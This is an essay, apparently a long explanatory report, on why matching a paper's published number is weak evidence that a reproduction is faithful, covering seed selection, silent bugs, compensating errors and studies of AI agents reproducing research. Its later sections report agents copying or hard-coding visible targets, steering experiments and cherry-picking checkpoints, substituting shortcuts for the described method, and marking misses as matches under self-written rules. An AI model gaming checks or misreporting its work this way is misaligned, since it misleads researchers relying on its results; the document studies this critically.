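A published number can be too high even without a bug or data leak. Suppose a classifier's true average accuracy is 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across seeds. Researchers train it with ten seeds and publish the best result. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published accuracy will typically be about 79.5%.

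An agent then follows the paper exactly and trains the classifier once. With a tolerance of ±0.5 points, it needs a result between 79.0% and 80.0%, which is between 1 and 2 standard deviations above the true average:

P(match) = Φ(2.0) − Φ(1.0) = 0.977 − 0.841 = 0.136

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed result falls below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The agent has about a 14% chance of matching. If the published number had been the average, any result between 77.5% and 78.5% would have matched, and the agent's chance would have been 38%.

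The more runs the authors choose from, the harder it becomes to match the result:

| Published value | Typical figure | Chance that one faithful run matches |
|---|---|---|
| Average of many runs | 78.0% | 38% |
| Best of 3 | 78.8% | 29% |
| Best of 5 | 79.2% | 20% |
| Best of 10 | 79.5% | 14% |
| Best of 20 | 79.9% | 7% |
| Best of 100 | 80.5% | 2% |

Being more careful makes the agent less likely to match the published number. If it trains the classifier 25 times and reports the average, that average has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points around 78.0%, so the chance that it reaches 79.0% is less than one in a million. But if the agent trains ten times and reports only its best result, as the authors did, it matches 62% of the time. This is faithful to the protocol if the authors wrote that they report the best of ten seeds. Otherwise, the agent has adopted an unstated practice that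 happens to bring it closer to the target.

An unfaithful program can also be more likely to match than a faithful one. Suppose another agent adds a step that isn't in the paper and raises the true average to 79.5%. One run of this program matches 38.3% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the faithful program, so the likelihood ratio of faithful to unfaithful is about 0.36. If the two programs were equally likely beforehand, a match lowers the probability of the faithful one from 50% to 26%.

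If enough people attempt the reproduction, the direction of their misses shows whether the published number was lucky, but one agent with one run can't see this pattern. Faithful runs that miss are equally likely to land above or below the range when the target is a true average. If the target is instead the best of ten runs, 84% of faithful runs fall below the range and only 2% land above it.

A published number can be lucky even if nobody cheated. Suppose ten laboratories each test a similar idea once, and a conference accepts only the paper with the highest score. The laboratory behind that paper ran one experiment and reported it honestly, but its result is the best of ten. Anyone who chooses papers to reproduce because of their impressive results adds another round of selection.

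### How often authors select results

Psychologists have studied this kind of selection for longer than machine learning researchers have. Journals have tended to publish statistically significant results, and a small study can only produce one if its estimate is unusually large. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and a study compares two groups of 50 people. The standard error is √(2/50) = 0.2, so the estimate has to be at least 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 to be significant, which is almost double the true effect. About 17% of such studies reach significance, and their estimates average about 0.50.

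Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a Type M error (M for magnitude). They recommend calculating the likely exaggeration from a realistic guess at the true effect, not from the published estimate, which may already be inflated. Selection of this kind probably explains much of the drop in effect sizes in the large psychology replication projects.

Flexible analysis makes lucky results more likely. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The simulated researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants if the first result wasn't significant, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions. With all four options, 61% of the experiments gave at least one significant result, instead of the 5% the test is supposed to allow. They also used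 such flexibility in a real experiment and obtained statistically significant evidence that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people younger.

An agent that reproduces a selected psychology result will usually match it, because it analyses data from the same people. In the best-of-ten example, the published number came from a lucky seed, and the agent draws a new one. Matching the published number therefore doesn't reveal selection in the data, and faithful reproductions fail the test when the selection was among seeds.

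In machine learning, authors can select among versions of a model as well as among seeds. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. The highest-scoring of 27 versions may be better than the others, but its score will also tend to include some luck.

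Luck affects scores more on small test sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined models that other researchers had trained to solve mathematics problems. One popular test has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Changing the random seed alone could change a model's score a lot. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models under the same conditions, many of the reported improvements were much smaller.

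Authors can also make a new method look good by putting less effort into the method they compare it with. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a language model's weights during training, could train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers and tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals. The best alternatives were then about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast for the largest, which had 1.2 billion weights.

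Matching a paper's numbers doesn't show whether the older method it compares against was badly tuned. If the paper states the settings for both methods, a faithful agent will use them, reproduce both numbers and find the same gap. To discover that the gap is too large, the agent would have to depart from the paper and tune the older method.

The gzip paper shows that the choice of competitors matters too. It included a classifier based on word counts for the English datasets, but not for the African-language ones. When Opitz tested one, it averaged 87.8% across seven datasets, compared with 88.1% for BERT and 73.0% for gzip with random tie-breaking. The word-count classifier also beat gzip when each category had only five examples, the setting in which gzip had looked strongest against BERT. On the Swahili data, for instance, it scored 63.9% and gzip 42.6%. But Jiang's team also chose the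 settings of the neural competitors by their accuracy on the test set, which tends to inflate their scores and so works against gzip.

### Reproducing a mistake on purpose

Reproducing a wrong number can still be useful, because it can reveal the mistake that produced it. If Schutte had reported only an accuracy of 87.6%, readers could reasonably have suspected a bug in the new code. But Schutte showed that the same code gives 93.7% with the original scoring and 87.6% without it, so the scoring explains the difference, not a bug in the new code.

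The investigator changes one thing at a time. They build a version that should be correct, add the suspected mistake and check whether the result moves to the published value. If they have the original code, they can instead reproduce the published number first, then correct one fault and see how far the result moves. Kapoor and Narayanan compared reported and corrected civil-war results to show what leakage had contributed. Other researchers took a similar approach when they rebuilt a published fit to correct the Chinchilla scaling law for language models.

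An investigator who tries enough possible mistakes will eventually find one that matches the published number by chance. The gzip diagnosis is convincing because the rule for ties has no setting to adjust, and the same rule recovers the published accuracy on many datasets. Herndon and colleagues had less to match, but they could see the faults in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, so they did not have to infer them from the result.

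The diagnosis can also leave part of the gap unexplained. On the Ohsumed medical abstracts, Schutte got 48.1% with the original scoring and Opitz got 48.4%, but the paper reports 52.1%. Two independent implementations agree with each other but not with the paper, so there is probably another difference, perhaps in the version of the data. An investigator who looked only at AG News would have thought the tie rule explained the whole gap.

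Agents could easily do this kind of work, since rerunning a program with one line changed takes little effort. But a grader that checks only for the published number gives them no reason to. An agent that submits 93.7% passes even if it copied the scoring without noticing what it does, while one that submits 87.6% and explains the discrepancy fails, although its report is far more useful to someone deciding whether to use gzip.

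## Can an unfaithful implementation give the right number?

Even when the published number is accurate, an agent can match it with a program that doesn't do what the paper describes. The agent's mistake may leave the metric unchanged, two mistakes may cancel out, or the agent may have built a different method that performs equally well.

### Mistakes that leave the score unchanged

Silent bugs are more dangerous than bugs that stop a program with an error message, because they let the program finish and print a result that can be mistaken for a success. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a tool for checking neural networks written with the PyTorch library and sorts 28 problem reports from an earlier collection. Six were questions, and of the 22 bugs, 13 raised an error and nine were silent.

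Silent bugs differ in how they affect the final number. In one of the nine, the program never resets its running total of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The loss it prints is wrong, but the classifier can still learn normally and reach the right accuracy. In another, the program shuffles the inputs and their labels separately, so the classifier learns from labels that belong to other examples. Its accuracy should fall to roughly what guessing would give, and comparing it with the target would immediately reveal a problem.

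Matching is good at detecting mistakes of the second kind. According to *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024), silent bugs in a model's structure or training typically lead to low accuracy, or to accuracy that stops improving. Bugs with smaller effects are harder to detect. One bug in *torchtest2* left dropout on during testing. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training to make it more robust, and the program should turn it off before measuring accuracy. If it stays on, the drop in accuracy may be small enough to look like ordinary variation between random seeds.

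Many silent bugs are also outside the code that a reader would check first. *torchtest2* reports that a tool that examines only the model could not detect 15 of the 18 silent training errors in a second collection. Those 15 were in places such as the training loop, the data loading and the software that spreads training across several processors.

An agent can inherit a bug from a library. *TTrace* (2025) reports 11 silent bugs from the histories of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two Nvidia libraries for training large models, and three new ones in the latest stable releases. Nvidia confirmed all three new bugs. In some of the bugs, a calculation used outdated or wrongly scaled inputs. If the original researchers and the agent both train with an affected version, their numbers may agree even though neither program does what the paper says.

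### How often accuracy misses a fault

Researchers can measure how sensitive a score is to faults by inserting some and checking whether the score changes. This is called mutation testing, and programmers used it on ordinary software long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) based the faults they inserted on records of real ones. They wrote 24 kinds of change, such as giving some training examples the wrong labels, lowering the learning rate or replacing the loss function. They tried 670 versions of these changes on five systems, including one that reads handwritten digits and one that steers a simulated car. They trained each changed system 20 times and compared it with 20 runs of the original. A fault counted as detected if the difference in scores was statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation.

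This test detected 280 of the 670 faults (42%). The other 390 had no clear effect, even though Humbatova and colleagues measured scores on the training data, where they expected faults to show most clearly. For example, training without a validation set (data held back to monitor progress) made no detectable difference in any of the five systems.

The 58% escape rate does not apply to real mistakes. For many kinds of fault, the program searched for the mildest version it could still detect, so it tried many versions near the limit of detection. On the other hand, graders of reproductions rarely have 20 runs of each program, so they can miss small faults that Humbatova and colleagues could detect.

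Sensitivity also depends on the test data. The digit reader gets about 99% of its test images right, and many of them are easy. Humbatova and colleagues made a weaker test set by keeping only the 4,813 of the 10,000 images that the original model classified with complete confidence. After they excluded kinds of fault with too little data to judge, the full test set detected all the faults that the training data had revealed. The easy images detected only about 12%. For the simulated car, a weaker test set reduced detection from 77% to zero. A match on a benchmark where almost every method scores 99% is therefore weak evidence that the agent built the right method.

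*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) examined whether inserted faults behave like real ones by comparing them with 86 real faults from four public collections. Faults inserted before training, as in *DeepCrime*, resembled the real ones more closely than changes made to a trained network. This supports the general approach but doesn't supply the missing rate, because the study included only real faults that had an observable effect on the model's behaviour.

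They look for individual test examples that the correct program labels correctly and the faulty program gets wrong, which can expose faults that a comparison of accuracies would miss. Suppose a fault makes a classifier fail on 200 images that it used to get right and succeed on 200 that it used to get wrong. Its accuracy stays the same, but comparing the predictions image by image would reveal the change. To use this method on a reproduction, a grader would need the original model's predictions and would have to allow for the fact that two faithful runs with different seeds also disagree about some images.

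### Mistakes that cancel

*Compensating errors* are two or more mistakes whose effects on the final number cancel. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 80.0% for an image classifier. The authors used data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, such as flipped or cropped versions, as well as the originals. The agent forgets this step, which costs 2.1 points. It also downloads a version of the training set that contains some of the test images, which adds 2.0 points:

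80.0 − 2.1 + 2.0 = 79.9

A grader with any ordinary tolerance would accept 79.9%. Training again with more seeds wouldn't reveal the two mistakes, because both are present in every run and the average would stay at 79.9%. Checking the F1 score wouldn't help much either.

The measurement that exposes the problem is the accuracy on test images that are not in the training set. If there are 10,000 test images and the classifier gets every duplicated one right, about 905 duplicates are enough to add 2.0 points. Assuming that the duplicated images are otherwise no easier than the rest, the results would be:

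| Program | All 10,000 images | The 905 duplicated images | The other 9,095 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the paper | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Omits augmentation | 77.9% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Omits augmentation and trains on the 905 images | 79.9% | 100% | 77.9% |

The last column excludes the accuracy gained from the duplicates but still reflects the accuracy lost to the missing augmentation. The agent can calculate it without further training by searching for duplicates and reusing the predictions it has already made. If the paper reports how much accuracy falls without augmentation, trying to reproduce that fall would also expose the omission.

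Mistakes are more likely to cancel by accident if some raise accuracy and others lower it. If each mistake changes the accuracy by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, two independent mistakes will leave the result within 0.5 points of the correct value about 14% of the time. But most mistakes probably lower accuracy. If each one lowers it by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the chance is 0.6%.

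Errors in an implementation usually cancel out only if one of them raises the score, such as leakage or a lenient scoring rule. This is also more likely if the agent can see the target and stops looking for errors once the numbers agree.

#### An exact cancellation

The augmentation and the duplicates happened to have effects of similar size. Other changes cancel exactly, whatever the data.

Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples. For each batch, the program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss, and multiplies it by the learning rate to get the step. Suppose the paper averages the loss over a batch of *B* examples, giving a gradient *g*, and uses a learning rate η. The agent adds the losses up instead, so its gradient is *B* times as large. It also divides the learning rate by *B*:

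paper's step = −η × *g*

agent's step = −(η ÷ *B*) × (*B* × *g*) = −η × *g*

With plain gradient descent, both programs produce the same classifier, apart from rounding, as long as every batch has *B* examples. The agent's program can reasonably be called faithful, because it carries out the same training procedure written in a different way. The implementations with the forgotten augmentation and the duplicated images give nearly the same accuracy on one test set, but they are never equivalent to the paper's method in this sense.

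But the equivalence fails if the training procedure uses the size of the gradient or the learning rate for anything else. Gradient clipping, for example, shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, a batch of 64 and an average gradient of length 0.5, the paper's program does not change the gradient. The agent's summed gradient has length 32, so the agent's program shrinks it to length 1 and then multiplies it by a learning rate 64 times smaller than the paper's. The step is then 32 times too small.

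Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, breaks the equivalence too. In the usual form, the program adds λ × *w* to the gradient, where *w* is the weight and λ sets the strength:

paper's step = −η × (*g* + λ*w*)

agent's step = −(η ÷ *B*) × (*B* × *g* + λ*w*) = −η × (*g* + λ*w* ÷ *B*)

With a batch size of 64, the agent's weight decay is 64 times too weak. This error may have a small effect on accuracy on one dataset and a large effect on another, so the program could match the paper's first result and miss the second.

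The effect also depends on the optimizer. Adding the losses and lowering the learning rate to compensate is harmless with plain gradient descent. Adam, however, already divides each gradient by its typical size, so adding the losses instead of averaging them makes almost no difference, and the lower learning rate makes every step about 64 times too small. An agent that learned the trick on plain gradient descent and reused it with Adam would introduce a serious bug.

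#### Why mutation testing says little about cancellation

*DeepCrime* inserts one fault at a time. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that *DeepCrime* can change a model's activation function or its loss function, but not both together, while real faults can involve several changes. Ahmed and colleagues' 86 real faults have 151 category labels, almost two each. More than a third of the faults involve settings such as the learning rate, and almost as many involve the activation function.

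Mutation testing has traditionally relied on the coupling effect, the assumption that test data good enough to detect simple errors will also detect more complex ones. Ahmed and colleagues cite strong evidence for this in ordinary software. Compensating errors are an exception. A test that detects a loss of 2.1 points and a gain of 2.0 points separately can miss them when they occur together, because the net loss is only 0.1 points. The experiments with single faults therefore can't show how often errors cancel out.

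### Different methods, same score

An agent may also match the published number without making any mistake that affects performance, because it used a different method that works as well as the paper's. This is most likely when the paper's main idea contributes less than its authors think.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a case of this in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They studied PPO, a popular algorithm for training programs by trial and error. It is best known for a clipping rule, separate from the gradient clipping described above, that limits how much the program's behaviour can change in one update. PPO had generally outperformed an older algorithm, TRPO, and people tended to credit the clipping rule.

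The standard PPO code also contained several other improvements that appeared only in the code or were described as minor details. They included rescaling the rewards, gradually lowering the learning rate and choosing the starting weights in a particular way. Engstrom and colleagues tested the algorithms with and without these improvements and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. A version that kept them but dropped the clipping rule performed about as well as full PPO.

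An agent could therefore leave out the clipping rule that PPO is known for, keep the implementation details it had picked up from other people's code, and still match the published scores. An agent that implemented clipping exactly as described but left out those details could fall short.

In a well-known example from climate science, models can reproduce the measured warming of the twentieth century even though they disagree about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms in response to a given change in its energy balance. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) examined how this was possible and found that models with a higher sensitivity tended to use a smaller forcing, which is the total human influence on the energy balance. The forcing differed by about a factor of two among the models, and much of the difference came from aerosols,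 small airborne particles that mostly cool the planet and whose effect was very uncertain.

The arithmetic is easy to see if warming is simply sensitivity multiplied by forcing, which ignores the time the oceans take to warm. The numbers here are invented:

| Model | Sensitivity (°C per unit of forcing) | Past forcing | Past warming | Warming with a future forcing of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8°C | 1.6°C |
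| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8°C | 3.2°C |

Both models match the past perfectly, but one predicts twice as much future warming as the other. The historical temperature record alone can't distinguish them, because it depends on the product of two uncertain quantities. A separate measurement of the cooling from aerosols could. The models Kiehl compared agreed with the measured warming for different reasons, so the agreement was poor evidence for any one model's sensitivity. The correlation Kiehl found does not make the models useless, or by itself show that modellers chose their aerosol values to fit the record.

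### How far agents depart from the paper

Experiments with agents show that departures from the published method are common, but few of them measure how often the unfaithful programs also match.

In *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility* (2025), Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues had a team of agents redo five highly cited studies of Alzheimer's disease. The agents all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had roles such as planner, engineer and critic. They received each study's abstract, its methods section and a slightly newer version of the patient data. Dobbins and colleagues checked 35 findings from the abstracts. An average or percentage counted as reproduced if it was within 1 of the published value, and a yes-or-no finding counted if it matched the published answer.

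The agents approximately recovered most of the findings in three of the five studies. They never used exactly the same statistical methods as the original researchers. One study, on racial disparities in the diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, used 12 cognitive tests and adjusted the scores for demographic differences. The agents used six tests and made no adjustment. They still found, as the original study had, that white participants were more likely than Black participants to meet the criteria for impairment.

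The percentages reveal the difference:

| Group | Meeting the criteria, original study | Meeting the criteria, agents |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 71.6% | 48.9% |
| Black participants | 57.9% | 41.3% |

The agents correctly identified which group had the higher rate but did not match the published percentages, so whether they pass depends on which of the two the grader checks. Most of the findings they recovered were yes-or-no results. They had also read the correct answers in the abstracts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the answers had been hidden.

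Some of the departures were harmless. In one study the agents replaced a specialised software package with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Dobbins and colleagues accepted this as a reasonable substitute. In one regression, the agents compared the other groups with Black participants instead of white participants, and Dobbins and colleagues judged that the regression did not support the findings because the numbers came out differently. That seems harsh if nothing else changed, since choosing another reference group changes which differences appear in the results but not the fitted model.

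The agents' more serious departures were partly excusable, because two of the studies mostly cited earlier papers for their statistical methods, and the agents did not receive those papers.

#### Checking the code against the paper

In *SA-Bench*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) checked agents' code directly. They divided 30 machine learning papers into 1,491 claims about how to implement the methods. One claim gives a batch size of 768 and 350 passes through the training data, and another gives the order in which to train two parts of a system. GPT-5.5 scored the code on each claim, from 0 if the feature was absent or contradicted the paper to 1 if it was fully correct. Its scores agreed with human checks about 87% of the time.

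Hu and colleagues tested four models, each in three different scaffolds. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a scaffold called PaperCoder, averaged 0.301 out of 1. The average over all 12 combinations was 0.221, and it varied with the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Number of claims | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 523 | 0.290 |
| Methods and formulas | 503 | 0.244 |
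| Order of steps | 165 | 0.190 |
| Datasets, comparisons and other parts of the protocol | 300 | 0.160 |

The agents often wrote something for a requirement but got it wrong. Of the judgments that gave a score of 0, 41% concerned code that used the right names but didn't implement what the paper described. Another 16% concerned placeholders the agent had never filled in. Letting agents run their code and fix the errors made little difference for most models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scaffold built around this kind of feedback scored only about 0.005 higher than a basic one. A program that implements the wrong formula can still run without producing an error message.

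SA-Bench never ran the finished programs, so it can't show how many would have matched the papers' numbers. Many would not have, since a program with placeholders in important places is unlikely to produce the right accuracy. The scores are more useful as a guide to the chance that code is faithful before anyone looks at its result. The models tested were weaker than the best available in late 2026, so that chance may be higher for current agents.

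*ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes code that runs and gives plausible results but replaces the original paper's algorithm with a generic training loop or alters part of its loss function. It calls this a recurring failure but does not say how often the results are close enough to the published numbers to count as a match.

#### Do closer numbers mean more faithful code?

There is some evidence that they do, at least on average. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 40 recent papers. They measured the performance gap between the agent's code and the official code, as a percentage of the larger value. Separately, experts rated from 1 to 10 how faithfully the agent's code carried out the paper's method. The gaps below are averages over ten kinds of task, and PaperRepro is the team's own system.

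| System | Average gap | Experts' rating of the method |
|---|---|---|
| PaperRepro | 10.0% | 8.45 |
| AutoReproduce | 34.7% | 6.23 |
| DeepCode | 53.3% | 5.12 |
| Paper2Code | 57.9% | 4.67 |

The two measures rank the systems in the same order, so systems whose numbers are closer to the official ones also tend to write more faithful code. This supports matching as a test. However, the gaps are very large compared with an ordinary tolerance, and code that didn't run counted as a gap of 100%, so the comparison mostly separates systems that usually work from systems that often fail. It is much weaker evidence about two programs that both come within 1% of the target, where compensating errors and missing components can make a match misleading.

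#### Can a model find the disagreement?

If a matching number can't show whether the code is faithful, someone has to compare the code with the paper. *SciCoQA* tested whether language models can do this, using its 92 real discrepancies between papers and their published code. In one, the paper describes multiplying a layer's output by one learned quantity and adding another. The code first squeezes both quantities into the range from 0 to 1, so the adjustment can never amplify the output or subtract from it, although the paper's formula allows both.

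The best of the 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. The models did better on the 543 artificial discrepancies, of which GPT-5 found 70.0%, but GPT-5 had also generated them. Most models did worst on the newest papers, which were less likely to be in their training data. This suggests that part of their success came from remembering the papers or the code.

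In a closer study of 20 papers, 88% of the discrepancies GPT-5 reported were real, but it found only about half of the 129 known ones, though newer models may find more. A warning from such a model therefore deserves attention, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that there are no discrepancies.

They were best at noticing when the code lacked a step described in the paper, because they knew from the text what to look for. They had the most trouble when the code contained an important component that the paper never mentioned. Some of the details that gave PPO most of its advantage were in the code but not in the paper.

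## What changes when the reproducer knows the target?

An agent that knows the published accuracy is 79.5% can use the number to cheat, to fill gaps in the paper or to find its own mistakes. The table lists the main possibilities, from crude to subtle.

| What the agent does | Example | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the number | Reports the 79.5% in the abstract without running anything | No |
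| Hard-codes it | Writes a program that prints 79.5% whatever the classifier does | No |
| Steers the experiment | Builds the expected behaviour into the starting weights, then keeps the saved version that shows it best | Only if the report discloses it, and even then it is not a faithful reproduction |
| Tries unstated details until one fits | Runs eight learning rates because the paper gives none, and keeps the one that scores 79.5% | Yes, if the report lists all eight |
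| Stops looking for bugs | Fixes mistakes until the accuracy reaches 79.5%, then submits | Yes, but mistakes that leave the number near the target survive |

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two known tendencies of language models that could lead to the cruder behaviours. One is sycophancy, in which a model changes its output to suit what the user seems to want. The other is specification hacking, in which it satisfies the literal wording of an instruction but not its purpose.

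The last row requires neither. Suppose the agent's first program contains three mistakes. One costs 3.0 points of accuracy, another costs 1.5, and a leak of test images into the training set adds 1.8:

79.5 − 3.0 − 1.5 + 1.8 = 76.8

The agent sees that 76.8% is too low and rereads its code. If it finds the 3.0-point mistake first, the accuracy rises to 79.8%. That is within half a point of the target, so the agent stops, with two mistakes still in the program. If it finds the 1.5-point mistake first, the accuracy rises only to 78.3%, so it keeps looking. Fixing the 3.0-point mistake then gives 81.3%, which is suspiciously high, and the agent goes on to find the leak.

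The debugging is honest in both cases, but only the second order of discovery produces a faithful program. An agent that didn't know the target would have had no reason to stop at 79.8% or to suspect that 76.8% was wrong.

### Ten tries at a lucky number

An agent can also reach a target by running the same code again. In the best-of-ten example, the method's true average is 78.0%, but the authors published their best run, 79.5%. One faithful run has about a 14% chance of landing within half a point of that. If the agent trains ten times and reports whichever run is closest to the target, the chance of a match is

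1 − 0.864¹⁰ = 0.77

An agent that reports its best run matches the published number 62% of the time, and some of its misses are overshoots. An agent that knows the target matches more often because it can pass over a run that scores 80.4% and report a closer one that scores 79.6%.

Repetition helps unfaithful code too. Suppose another program leaves out a component and averages 77.5%, with the same spread of 1 point between runs. If faithful and unfaithful code are equally likely at the start, the evidence from a match fades as the tries add up:

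| Independent tries | Faithful code matches at least once | Unfaithful code matches at least once | Probability of faithfulness after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6% | 69% |
| 10 | 77% | 46% | 62% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 96% | 51% |

The agent could avoid the problem by reporting all its runs, since readers would then see that 79.5% is unusual for this program.

An agent that could see the published coefficient and pick among its own runs would often have quite different values to choose from. Kohler and colleagues had two agents reproduce 20 social science papers three times each. When they compared the same coefficient across an agent's runs, 25% to 32% of the pairs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

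### Agents that could see the targets

Hans and Bilionis gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, the complete source files of four papers on machine learning for science. The files included the published tables and figures, but the agent could not use the authors' code. Two papers concern neural networks that learn to satisfy the equations of physics, and a third describes a way to discover equations from data. The agent worked on each paper three times from scratch.

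The reproducer first listed the results to reproduce and wrote its own acceptance rule for each, such as a maximum error or a pattern that the new figure had to show. It had to record each rule before judging the output, so that it couldn't loosen the rule after a miss. Automatic checks then required a log of the run that produced the result, a link from the code to the relevant passages of the paper, and a written comparison. They also rejected any output identical to a file from the paper.

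All 158 targets matched. The procedure pushed the agent toward this outcome, because a run counted as complete only when every target on its list had matched. If the agent stopped early, follow-up prompts told it to continue until every target matched. It could record that a result was not reproducible, but the run would then remain incomplete.

Hans and Bilionis also checked results against their own thresholds, which they based on the accuracy reported in the papers and kept the same for all three runs. They could do this for 13 quantities, and 37 of the 39 results were within the threshold. The other two had errors of 4.8%, against a threshold of 1%, and 16.4%, against a threshold of 10%. The agent had marked both as matched under its own rules.

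Only two of 39 failed, so lax rules probably don't explain most of the numerical matches. But this check covers only single-number results. Many of the other targets concern the shape of a curve or a distribution, and for those the evidence is one comparison that the agent itself recorded.

The agent's standards also changed from run to run. For one paper, it chose the same type of rule in all three runs for 19 of 20 results. For another, it did so for only 5 of 11, because it sometimes required a number to agree and sometimes only a pattern. Nothing indicates that it deliberately chose the easier type, but an agent that writes its own rules could do so.

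The logs contain 25 runs that the agent later replaced. Some had failed, some had unstable training, and in others the agent had missed a detail of the method. Replacing those is ordinary debugging. The harder cases to classify are those where the agent rejected a choice that had at first seemed plausible. This was also debugging if the agent went back to the paper and found that the choice was wrong, but it was tuning if the agent rejected the choice only because the result didn't match the published number.

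In one of three runs on the same paper, the agent logged 71 executions and replaced 11 of them. In the other two, it logged 12 each and replaced none. All three runs matched every target.

### Agents that could see everything but the figure

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri, Hughes and colleagues hid part of the answer while training Faraday, a fairly small language model that directs a stronger coding agent. Each of the 310 training and test tasks, drawn from 100 papers, is to reproduce one figure. The agent receives the paper with that figure blacked out. It has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor, so it often has to run a smaller version of the experiment.

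A judge model with access to the original figure scores the result. It assesses how closely the figures match, how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the code runs the described experiment, how the available computing time was used, and scientific integrity. The model that writes each task's marking scheme has no access to the original, to keep the scheme from focusing on exact values. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks.

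Blacking out a figure hides the exact curve, but the caption and text still indicate what it should show. In one task, the original authors had trained an LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, to generate a repeating rectangular wave. Faraday and the Codex baseline both failed in their first attempts at training. Codex then steered the network toward the wave by choosing its starting weights and adding extra training objectives. It saved versions of the network during training and picked one that showed the desired result.

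Faraday's own coding agent also tried a shortcut, building the network by hand instead of training it. Faraday stopped the agent and developed a training procedure that worked.

Another figure reports a test of whether skills that an agent learns while exploring the game Minecraft carry over to unfamiliar crafting tasks. Claude's best attempt gave the agent a ready-made library of skills for solving those tasks. Its figure could resemble the original even though the attempt never tested whether learned skills carried over.

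Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday had the largest lead, so the examples show that agents steer experiments but not how often they do. On average, Faraday scored about the same as Claude for integrity and for implementing the described method. It did better mostly by running more thorough experiments and reproducing more of the claims. Human experts ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the researchers had restricted these to attempts that the judge already considered much better.

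### Agents that saw no results

A *blinded target* is a published value hidden from the reproducer until the work is finished. Kohler and colleagues blinded their targets after finding that agents in early versions of their system often copied the results when they could see them.

The final experiment used 48 economics and political science papers classed as fully reproducible by the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research. One language model described each paper's methods without giving the findings. Another copied the layout of every results table and emptied the cells. The agents received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write code to fill in the cells.

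The paper and the authors' code remained on the same computer, outside the agent's assigned folder. Kohler and colleagues scanned the logs, inspected suspicious runs by hand, and repeated those that had leaked. A separate audit looked for results that an agent had typed into its program without calculating them. It rated 293 runs clean and 42 not clean. The clean runs averaged a grade of 3.03 out of 5, against 2.55 for the others, which makes sense because an agent that can't see the answer has nothing accurate to type in.

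How successful the blinded agents were depends on the measure:

| Measure | Best agent on that measure |
|---|---|
| Coefficients with the right sign | 91% |
| Coefficients within 1.96 original standard errors | over 80% |
| Coefficients identical after rounding | over 40% |
| Tables with an average grade of A or B | 60% |
| Papers with an average grade of A or B | 63% |

The first three rows count only the coefficients that the agents produced, and the agents left 19% blank on average. Agreement on signs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because always guessing "positive" would be right 68% of the time, and the weakest agent managed 75%. Exact agreement is much stronger evidence, because an agent is unlikely to match a hidden coefficient to the last printed digit by luck, and these agents did so more than 40% of the time across thousands of coefficients.

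Kohler and colleagues then had a language model trace the errors in poorly reproduced tables. It attributed the largest share to papers that described their code incompletely or wrongly, and the next largest to the agents. Other errors came from missing data or from mistakes in the extracted descriptions. These shares are rough, since people who checked 49 of the attributions confirmed only 33, and when Claude replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge on a subset, the share attributed to agents rose from 33% to 45%.

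Blinding prevents an agent from choosing its assumptions by checking which ones reproduce the published numbers. For example, one paper didn't explain how its data encoded political parties. One agent assumed that the code for Democrats was 100, and another assumed 200, which was correct. If the agents had seen the published coefficients, each could have tried both codes and kept the one that reproduced them. They would probably have found the right code, but the match would then have been weaker evidence that the rest of the program was faithful to the paper.

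### Agents asked for a particular result

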